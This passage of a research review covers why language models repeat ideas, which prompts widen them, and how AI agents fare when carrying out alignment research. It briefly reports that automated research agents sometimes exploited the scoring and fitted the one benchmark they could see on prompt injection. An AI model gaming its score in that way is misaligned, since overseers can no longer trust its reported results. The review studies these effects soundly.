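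The programme favours methods that make a model both safer and more capable, because companies would have a reason to adopt them. This is a sensible filter, but it would exclude any safety method that reduces performance, even one that few researchers are studying.

Building a prototype also produces evidence faster than encouraging someone to think differently, and others can learn from it even if it fails. The three papers show that AE Studio can turn unusual ideas into experiments, but not that those ideas were better than the ones the same engineers would have tested in an ordinary team. An outsider can't tell whether researchers overlooked an idea or considered it and found it weak.

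### Bringing in people from other fields

Some programmes recruit outsiders, hoping they will describe the problem in new ways. PIBBSS, a three-month summer fellowship, paired researchers from fields such as neuroscience, ecology, economics, law and philosophy with experienced alignment researchers. Conjecture says PIBBSS recruited a more diverse group than Refine did but, like Refine, had trouble attracting people from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

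PIBBSS also supported researchers outside the summer programme, including the neuroscientist Adam Shai. In 2024 Shai, the physicist Paul Riechers and colleagues borrowed a theory from physics to predict a geometric pattern in the internal activity of a small language model, and then found it. But Shai had started the work on a separate grant before joining PIBBSS, so PIBBSS may have helped an outsider who was already moving into alignment research.

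The organisers of a month-long seminar in 2026 tried to remove the pressure for quick results. *AFFINE* describes how 30 participants, most with a technical background, taught each other and discussed the foundations of alignment without having to produce anything. At first, many didn't believe that nothing was required and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Afterwards, participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10 on average, and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1.

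Such ratings mostly measure enthusiasm. People who give up a month for a seminar expect to like it, and nobody surveyed similar people who spent the month elsewhere for comparison. A seminar that requires no output is also especially hard to evaluate, since its organisers can't point to papers and may have to wait years for other evidence of its effects.

A programme with more suitable applicants than places could get better evidence with little extra work if it chose among them by lottery. Two years later, judges who don't know who was selected could read everyone's work and rate its quality and its distance from established approaches. One small cohort would include too few people, so several programmes would need to pool their results.

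## Why language models repeat ideas and which prompts spread them out

A researcher who wants another point of view can open a new session with a language model far more easily than recruit someone from another field, but a hundred sessions may produce much the same ideas. Separate sessions may begin with similar ideas, which lowers between-session diversity, and later ideas in a session may stay close to the first, which lowers within-session diversity. Some prompts reduce one kind of repetition but worsen the other. Nearly all the experiments used consumer products or short pieces of writing instead of alignment problems, and most measured the variety of the ideas but not their quality.

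### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and scored the similarity of each pair. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

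The study won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026). But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that it judged the similarity of answers to the same request only against the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is typically about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but less than the first comparison implied.

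The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original answers. The river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Most answers therefore shared one idea, but weaving and dozens of other comparisons did occasionally turn up, which suggests that a different prompt could bring them out more often.

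It is also unclear whether people would repeat themselves less than language models, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Why sessions start alike and then narrow

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) compares product ideas from language models with ideas from people and offers an explanation for the models' repetition. The explanation starts from the fact that each person knows only a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, a division of knowledge that Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that plans routes around migration seasons, while a software engineer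 who dislikes exercise might propose turning workouts into a game.

A language model learns from text by millions of such people, but training blends their knowledge. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across all of this text. It learns what is likely overall, without keeping the birdwatcher's knowledge separate from the engineer's. Preference training then combines many raters' judgements into one reward. Raters also tend to prefer conventional answers, even among equally correct ones, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), so even a reward that captured their preferences perfectly would favour conventional ideas. Every new session starts from the same trained model, so many sessions begin with the same few ideas.

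Repetition within a session comes instead from the way the model generates text, because each new token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. If the first idea is a smart device that tracks progress, the second is more likely to involve tracking, and two such ideas make a third more likely still. Deng and colleagues compare this to fixation in people.

This account is plausible, but their experiments measured the ideas the model produced, not what happened inside it. They didn't, for example, compare versions of one model with and without preference training. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which prompts reduce each kind of repetition than of what causes it.

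### What personas change

Deng and colleagues asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o for ten fitness product ideas each. Each person or session gave one idea at a time, with its own earlier ideas visible. To limit outside help, the researchers excluded people who spent more than a tenth of their time on other screens.

For their main measure, they had GPT-4o sort each idea by fitness goal, psychological need and type of product. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The scheme has 9 goals, 9 needs and 10 product types, which allow 810 combinations. A second model agreed with GPT-4o on 77% of the labels. They chose this scheme over embeddings because embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. Two human suggestions about eating more fruit had an embedding similarity of only 0.37, while a model's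 ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app.

Some sessions also included a persona prompt, which instructed the model to answer as a particular kind of person. The creative personas were 99 well-known figures, mostly from the fitness business, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon. The ordinary personas came at random from a public collection of invented descriptions and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

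| Source of ideas | Combinations covered by 99 sessions or people | Categories covered by ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |

The first ideas show how much the sessions' starting points differed. Ten ideas with the same goal, need and product type would cover only three of the scheme's 28 categories. Without a persona, the model's first ideas covered far fewer categories than people's did. With ordinary personas, they covered almost as many. The last column shows how quickly each session or person moved on to new categories, with a maximum of three per idea. By this measure, the model without a persona was no more fixated than people were.

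Ordinary personas may have worked better because fitness entrepreneurs often appear together in the text that models learn from, so the model connects them to similar ideas. An ink chemist and a library campaigner have much less in common. On this view, a persona only changes where the session starts, without giving the model anyone's creative ability, so naming a famous inventor helps only if it leads to a different starting point.

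The same persona also made the later ideas in a session more alike, because it stays in the conversation and influences every idea. A session that uses the persona of a ballet dancer's father, for example, may keep returning to dance. When Deng and colleagues pooled all 99 sessions, the wider range of starting points more than made up for this narrowing. Someone who runs only one session still gets the narrowing but has only one starting point.

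### Listing titles before developing ideas

Deng and colleagues tested a list-then-diversify prompt meant to reduce fixation, which they call chain-of-thought prompting. It asks for ten short titles, then for changes that make them bolder and more different from each other, and finally for a sentence about each. Short titles leave less text to influence the ideas that follow, and the request for differences counteracts the model's tendency to give the most typical answer.

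Human participants did a similar task, writing ten short summaries on one page and then revising and expanding them. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so the comparison uses 83 sessions or people per condition.

| Source of ideas | Combinations, standard request | Combinations, list-then-diversify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |
| People | 196 | 184 |

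Ordinary personas combined with the list-then-diversify prompt covered 22% more combinations than people did. Within each session, the prompt also increased the number of new categories that each further idea added, from 0.88 to 1.07 for ordinary personas but only from 1.02 to 1.04 for people.

Deng and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to drop an idea on request, just as trying not to think of a white bear can keep it in mind. This fits the earlier finding that people told to make their creatures different from the examples still copied the examples. Another possible explanation is that paid survey participants had little reason to rethink ten fitness products carefully. A researcher with a stake in the problem might revise more thoroughly.

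The model's gain also has more than one possible cause. The standard sessions produced full ideas one by one, while the list-then-diversify sessions produced all ten together. In a further test, Deng and colleagues asked the model only to make the finished ideas from the standard sessions bolder and more different. The number of combinations rose from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with ordinary personas, about a quarter of the gain from the full prompt in each case. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from drafting all the ideas together as short titles. A user who already has ten developed ideas may do better to start again with a list of titles than to ask for a revision.

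### The same prompts on newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Deng and colleagues repeated the experiments with two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives results for 99 sessions per condition. For comparison, the 99 people covered 208 combinations, and groups of ten first ideas from people covered 14.3 categories.

| Measure and prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
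|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in ten first ideas, no persona | 8.7 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| Combinations, no persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Combinations, list-then-diversify | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Combinations, ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Combinations, both | 264 | 274 | 263 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas covered barely more categories than ten copies of one idea would. Deng and colleagues think that training for reliability and for following instructions may concentrate a model's first ideas around one starting point. However, Gemini's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's, so newer models don't all produce less varied first ideas.

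Without personas, the list-then-diversify prompt raised the number of categories in the first ideas from 4.2 to 8.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but lowered it from 9.1 to 7.1 for Gemini. Personas separated sessions more reliably. The choice of persona mattered less than it had with GPT-4o, since famous-founder and ordinary-person personas produced equally varied first ideas in both newer models. Ordinary personas still led to somewhat more combinations overall.

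Nobody rated the quality of any of these ideas. A persona could lead a model to a rare combination that no customer would buy.

Personas may be riskier in alignment research, where a useful proposal usually depends on technical knowledge. Telling a model to answer as a ballet dancer's father might move it away from that knowledge as well as from its usual ideas. Deng and colleagues suggest that companies write their own personas to cover different customers and situations, and judge them by how varied the first ideas are. An alignment team could similarly choose a financial auditor, a survey designer and a security engineer, who all deal with misleading information. It is not yet known whether such personas would work better than random ones.

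### Creativity methods as prompts

Some techniques that people use against fixation can also be written into prompts. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested 25 prompts on five models from Google, OpenAI, xAI, Alibaba and Meta. They wrote 81 briefs, including one for an irrigation system and one for promoting diversity in a university. They made six more versions of each brief by adding adjectives that ranged from typical to surprising.

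Two of the prompts simply asked for many creative solutions. Nineteen explained an established method and its steps. These included brainstorming, SCAMPER, TRIZ, design thinking (which begins with users' needs), and C-K theory (which has designers move between concepts and existing knowledge). The other four were written for language models and told them to avoid their usual categories of idea. The prompts did not include the twenty research heuristics described earlier, which are also available as an add-on for language models.

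An idea's novelty was its embedding distance from the nearest idea that the plain requests had produced. The table gives the average novelty of all the ideas in a list and of the five most novel.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Novelty, all ideas | Novelty, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (two) | 19–24 | 0.47 | 0.57–0.59 |
| Design thinking (four) | 14–15 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.55–0.57 |
| C-K theory (four) | 10–11 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.53–0.56 |
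| SCAMPER | 12 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Best TRIZ prompt | 9 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Best brainstorming prompt | 30 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Best prompt written for models | 24 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

In tests by Carichon and colleagues, most prompts based on creativity methods raised average novelty at least slightly, but one design-thinking prompt scored below both plain requests, and the gain from SCAMPER was not statistically significant. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that such prompts consistently beat plain requests. The plain requests may also have been at a disadvantage, because the ideas they produced served as the standard for what was familiar.

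Short instructions often did better than elaborate methods. The second-best of the prompts written for models is little more than a plain request with the phrase "let's go outside conventional categories of ideas". Carichon and colleagues suspect that explicit words such as "wild" and "unconventional" matter more than a method's steps. TRIZ is an exception, since one of its prompts had the highest average novelty of all 25. The number of ideas also affects the score for a list's five most novel ideas, because a list of 24 has more chances to include five unusual ideas than a list of 12. This helps explain why SCAMPER beat the plain requests on average novelty but not on the top-five score.

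Surprising and negative adjectives in the task wording also led to more novel ideas, although the ideas within each list became more alike. The models' ideas were less novel on classic creativity tasks, which were probably in their training data, than on the full set of briefs. An alignment researcher might therefore get more unusual suggestions by describing a problem without its standard name, though this is a guess based on a different kind of task.

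The five models' solutions remained similar to each other whatever the prompt, and leaned heavily towards digital technology. A prompt that makes one model's ideas more unusual can still shift every model's ideas in the same direction.

Carichon and colleagues measured the distance between texts, but nobody judged whether the ideas were useful. They checked how many keywords each idea shared with its brief and how predictable its wording was, but an unworkable plan can pass both checks. Distance between texts can also exaggerate how many new ideas there are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. The spread of the embeddings more than tripled by one measure, but the effective number of different ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that was not statistically significant. Much of the extra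 variety may have been in the wording, though the count is uncertain because many of the new answers were labeled "other".

### Sampling and training

The simplest alternative to a new prompt is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. When Deng and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, the number of combinations rose only from 89 to 97. At 2.0, the text was often incoherent. Temperature affects the choice of each token, so it can change how an idea is phrased without changing the idea.

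Jiang and colleagues tried a more elaborate method, min-p sampling, which rules out tokens that are much less likely than the most likely one and so allows a higher temperature. It reduced near-identical answers, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They argue that training should preserve variety by default, without requiring users to choose special settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's failure is weak evidence about other remedies, because human ratings collected by its own inventors show no gain in diversity.

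Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. For example, if a model gives five jokes about coffee, the user doesn't always get the most typical one. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about the same as or worse than asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with many possible answers, a list of 100 from GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A small Llama model reached 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. These questions tested whether a model could list many answers, which is easier than inventing a new approach to a research problem.

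Changing the model itself can have larger effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models' output is sometimes more varied than the human text it is meant to resemble. Further training on examples can bring variety closer to the right level, whether it starts too low or too high, while training on preferences tends to reduce it. A team with an open model could therefore train it on a broad collection of research proposals. If the proposals came from a narrow field, the model would learn to produce a narrow range of ideas.

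Variety can also disappear when a model chooses among ideas. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and many different answers received similar average ratings. Scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges agreed with these ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since removing the clearly good and clearly bad answers lowers the correlation for any imperfect judge. Still, a small difference in a model's scores is a weak reason to choose one good idea over another, because it may reflect the model's preference for the more familiar idea.

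### Repetition in research ideas

Tests on scientific ideas are rarer. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic remained. The proportion of new ideas also fell as the model generated more. The count depends on the text-similarity threshold they used to identify duplicates, but only a very different threshold would change the conclusion that the model mostly repeated itself.

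Scoring each idea for novelty can't reveal repetition across a set of ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the published literature and still follow a handful of templates. Someone has to examine the whole set, as *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* does by comparing the range of models' ideas with the range in human-written papers.

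Using a team of AI agents doesn't guarantee more varied ideas. One agent may propose hypotheses while another criticises them, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that models trained on similar literature may repeat the same consensus and errors. It recommends giving them different data, starting assumptions and search methods. For a problem such as flattery, one session could start with papers on training, another with research on leading questions in opinion surveys, and a third with only transcripts of the failure. Unlike a persona, which changes only whom the model imitates, this would give each session different information.

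A more varied set of proposals may not contain a better one. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI for Auto-Research* that generated ideas often get worse when someone implements them. Chen and colleagues' set-up, which scores a method after half an hour of training, could be used to measure both variety and quality on alignment problems. An experimenter could run 99 sessions with each kind of prompt on one of the ten failures and count the distinct methods. Testing all 990 proposals from one kind of prompt would take about 495 hours of training, but a random sample of 100 would take 50. The results would show whether personas and lists of titles lead to better methods or only to more variety.

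## Results when AI-generated research ideas are carried out

A prompt that makes a model's ideas more varied helps researchers only if some of the extra ideas work. In several studies, people or AI agents have carried out a model's research ideas, and two of the most recent did so on alignment problems. None of the studies tested an instruction such as "reverse an assumption". The closest they came was giving each agent a different starting direction.

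### Ratings before anyone did the work

The first large comparison of human and AI research ideas had experts rate the ideas without carrying them out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to propose new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as safety, bias and factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model now far behind the best, wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing which ones people had written.

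The experts gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Overall scores were about the same (4.85 and 4.68). The experts rated the agent's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent could choose from thousands of its own. The ratings were also noisy. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed on whether the idea belonged near the top or the bottom only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but barely with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well by seeming new.

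Scores also depended on who chose among the agent's ideas. The agent picked its favourites by comparing proposals in pairs. When one of the researchers picked from the same pool instead, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the agent's, and the average overall score rose from 4.85 to 5.34. That gain is nearly three times the gap between the agent's picks and the human ideas, though it depends on one person's choices.

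### Scores after researchers carried out the ideas

The execution study mentioned earlier, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed up by assigning each of 43 researchers one of these ideas at random, within topics they preferred. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their ideas and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

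| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on effectiveness and on all three other measures, though the remaining differences could be due to chance.

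Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed small improvements, missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. The model was also worse at planning feasible experiments. Six of its 24 ideas included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic grading to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

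Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. Before the work began, the 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the rating study. A group that starts with unusually generous ratings tends to get lower ones when rated again. But this would explain only about half a point of the 1.88-point fall, and the human ideas' scores hardly fell.

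On most measures, an idea's score before it was carried out was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The relation was moderately negative for excitement about the model's ideas. A team that ranks proposals by how exciting they sound may therefore do no better than chance.

The study was stricter than normal research because the researchers could change datasets and other experimental details but not the proposed method. They therefore could not revise a promising idea after a disappointing first result. The study also covered only prompting methods, which take fewer resources to test than most alignment research.

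### Agents that test ideas and try again

AI agents can now carry out research ideas, so researchers can test hundreds of them. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns each idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. In one task, language models looked for better ways to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. After the first of ten rounds, the models wrote some ideas by combining the strengths of earlier successes, and wrote others after being told to make them completely different from what they had already tried.

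The best method reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the standard method and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found this method in an early round by removing parts of the standard method and then tuning the settings. In a second task, the search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but training took 2.1 minutes with the best human solution. Two of the three models stopped improving early.

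The researchers also trained a model to propose better ideas by rewarding it for each idea's measured result. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea did not improve. On the second task, two simple, reliable ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end. Rewarding each idea separately raised the average but reduced variety, and research usually needs variety more than a high average.

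Loss of variety can also be hard to see. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit a training program and keep the edits that improve a score. Over 500 rounds, the agents kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, gains on that score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests.

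He and colleagues then made the agents favour neglected kinds of change and reject proposals too similar to recently accepted ones. The share of the gain that carried over to tests not used in the search rose from 41% to 67%, while the gain on the agents' own score fell by only 1.4%. This is unusually direct evidence that keeping ideas varied can improve results, since the new rules gave the agents no extra test data. Raising the temperature again had little effect.

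A simpler procedure, which drew changes at random from a list the model had written at the start, also did surprisingly well. Its gain on the main score was only about half the standard agent's, but a much larger share of that gain carried over to separate tests. Multiplying the gain by the share that carried over gives a gain on those tests of roughly 80% to 98% of the standard agent's, depending on the task. Much of what the standard agent appeared to learn from feedback was therefore specific to the score it was trying to raise. The tasks were ordinary machine learning with small models, and most conditions had only three runs.

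### Nine automated researchers on one alignment problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the closest test of different starting points on an alignment problem. They had automated alignment researchers work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a stronger model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model represents people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

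In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model had about 0.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the strong one had 4 billion. The agents could not see the correct answers. They sent predictions to a separate server, which returned a score called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's accuracy with weak supervision − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (strong model's accuracy with correct answers − weak model's accuracy).

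Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it were trained on the correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% without those answers has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. A team of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which ran their own experiments and shared findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days. With the invented accuracies above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

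Each of these nine agents had started with a different, deliberately vague direction. Examples in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, include using tools that examine a model's internal activity and changing how much weight each training example receives. A second team of nine had the same problem and tools but no assigned directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas, though their PGR still reached almost three times the human figure, or a little below 0.69.

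### Measuring how the agents divided their effort

To track idea diversity, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the training data, combining several models, or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current choices:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of agents working on a given family, and the sum covers every family in use. The result is in bits. If nine agents work on nine families, each share is 1/9 and H = log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. If seven agents work on one family and the other two work on one each, the three terms are 0.282, 0.352 and 0.352, for a total of 0.99 bits.

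Raising 2 to the power of H turns bits into an equivalent number of equally popular families, which is easier to picture.

| Division of nine agents | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally popular families |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on each of nine families | 3.17 | 9 |
| Three agents on each of three families | 1.58 | 3 |
| Seven, one and one | 0.99 | 2 |
| All nine on one family | 0 | 1 |

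The undirected agents' entropy fell quickly as they concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out. Some of that difference was inevitable because the directed agents were told to start in different places. The more informative results are that the directed agents stayed apart while they could read each other's results, and that their best score was higher.

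The measure counts two agents with quite different ideas as identical if both ideas fall under self-training. It also does not account for quality, so nine agents working on nine hopeless approaches would get the highest possible value.

Several different methods succeeded on this problem. One reached a PGR of 0.93 by looking inside the strong model for signs of which answers it treated as true. Another scored 0.75 by keeping the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model grouped similar texts. A third scored 0.68 by training first on the examples the weak model labeled with the most confidence. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail, so they question whether automated research needs good taste, as critics maintain, or only enough variety and cheap experiments.

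### Vague directions against detailed instructions

While developing the system, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. The workflow required agents to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a small check, train fully and then analyse the results. Agents that chose their own steps often tested an idea's main assumption with an experiment that used little compute before starting full training. The fixed sequence pushed them into full training too soon.

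Agents given specific ideas written in advance also did much worse than agents given vague directions. Claude wrote a large pool of these ideas, but many were again forms of self-training. More rounds of sampling and debate reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Many ideas that sounded sensible also failed, and agents committed to them wasted time they could have spent following up early results. A vague direction such as "reweight the data" lets an agent change its method after the first experiment.

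These comparisons come from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale. The lists and the vague directions also differed in source as well as detail, since Claude wrote the lists and the researchers supplied the directions. A fairer test would have people write both a vague and a specific version of the same nine starting points.

### How much credit the directions deserve

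The directions the researchers chose may have given the agents useful knowledge about the problem. Someone who suggests examining a model's internal activity has already judged that this might help. To separate the effects of knowledge and variety, an experimenter could give all nine agents the same good direction, or give each one a direction drawn at random from a textbook, but Wen and colleagues did not try either.

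The main comparison also used only one team of each kind and one dataset. The nine agents in a team shared their findings, so a single lucky discovery could improve all their results, which therefore can't be treated as independent trials. The gap between the teams looks large, but without repeated runs nobody can tell how often it would appear.

Anthropic says the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective score. On most alignment problems, an agent would not get a reliable score after each attempt. Assigning directions may also increase variety less when the task is open-ended. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares research proposals from six models with the work of human research communities, assigning a direction led four of the models to cite up to three times as diversely as people did, but none of the six matched the human diversity of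 ideas.

The two scores give only a rough comparison between the agents and people, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for far longer in total. The agents could also submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked, so some of their 0.97 score came from fitting those questions. In both alignment studies, agents sometimes exploited the scoring instead of solving the problem, so high scores need to be checked on data the agents could not influence.

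Such checks gave mixed results. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still twice the human baseline for coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. They suspect that their way of eliciting the model's preferences was too simple, but the agents' methods also tended to depend on features of the models and data they were developed on.

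### Starting directions across ten alignment failures

A later, larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten alignment failures. It is also the source of the earlier example of a filter for surprising methods. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared literature survey, then proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. The agents' top method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen.

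For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. The scoring was harsh on first attempts, because a method got zero if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of who has better first ideas.

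On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method were much the same. Both trained the model to give its own honest answer when a user pressured it. This approach extends the consistency training described at the start of this report.

Chen and colleagues also used the human ideas as starting points. In 30 runs, they gave the agents one detailed human proposal and told them to implement it faithfully and then improve or replace it. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. All the agents had read the same kind of literature survey, so the experiment tested the value of a human starting point rather than human knowledge.

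A further experiment, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training), came closer to the April comparison. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas began with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for those with a shared idea, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of every eleven methods belong to the same family. The teams with no human idea had the highest average score at the end, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

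This result conflicts with the April finding and is based on more runs. The April difference may have been partly luck. The starting points in April were also broad areas to explore, whereas those in August were complete proposals that the agents had to implement first. This difference may matter, since there were development runs in which specific ideas did worse than vague ones. The large literature on jailbreaks may also have led every team to the same few methods, whereas weak-to-strong supervision has fewer established solutions. No experiment has yet compared vague directions, detailed ideas and no guidance on the same problem with several teams of each kind.

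Agents can also settle on one type of method without losing much. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, but scores kept rising. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when their ideas were slightly more varied than later. This is weak evidence that variety helps, because early gains are usually the easiest. On two failures, agents switched training methods midway when another began to do better, so favouring one method did not always stop them from changing it.

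Limiting which approaches the agents could use hurt performance much more. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents restricted to training a model on example answers closed at most 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score, even though they could write any examples and tried more methods than any other team. When they could also train the model to match its own outputs under different conditions, the figure rose to 18.7%, and with no restriction it was 26.4%. Each setup was run only once, but the differences are large. They fit the earlier calculation that many ideas of one kind can be worth less than a few of different kinds.

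The choice of test mattered at least as much as the choice of ideas. A team working on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page take over a model, saw its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a related one, and it widened the gap on another by 11.9%. A wider range of ideas would mainly have given the agents more ways to fit the one benchmark they could see.

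## A working procedure for researchers and AI assistants

AI agents can search for methods on their own when a problem has a reliable score. On fuzzier problems, a researcher is more likely to work alongside a model, and there is less evidence about how to do that well. In 46 of the 61 studies covered by *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025), the model generated all the ideas without human input. The experiments on people working with AI used sketches, stories, products and short arguments, not alignment problems.

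### What happens when people generate ideas with AI help

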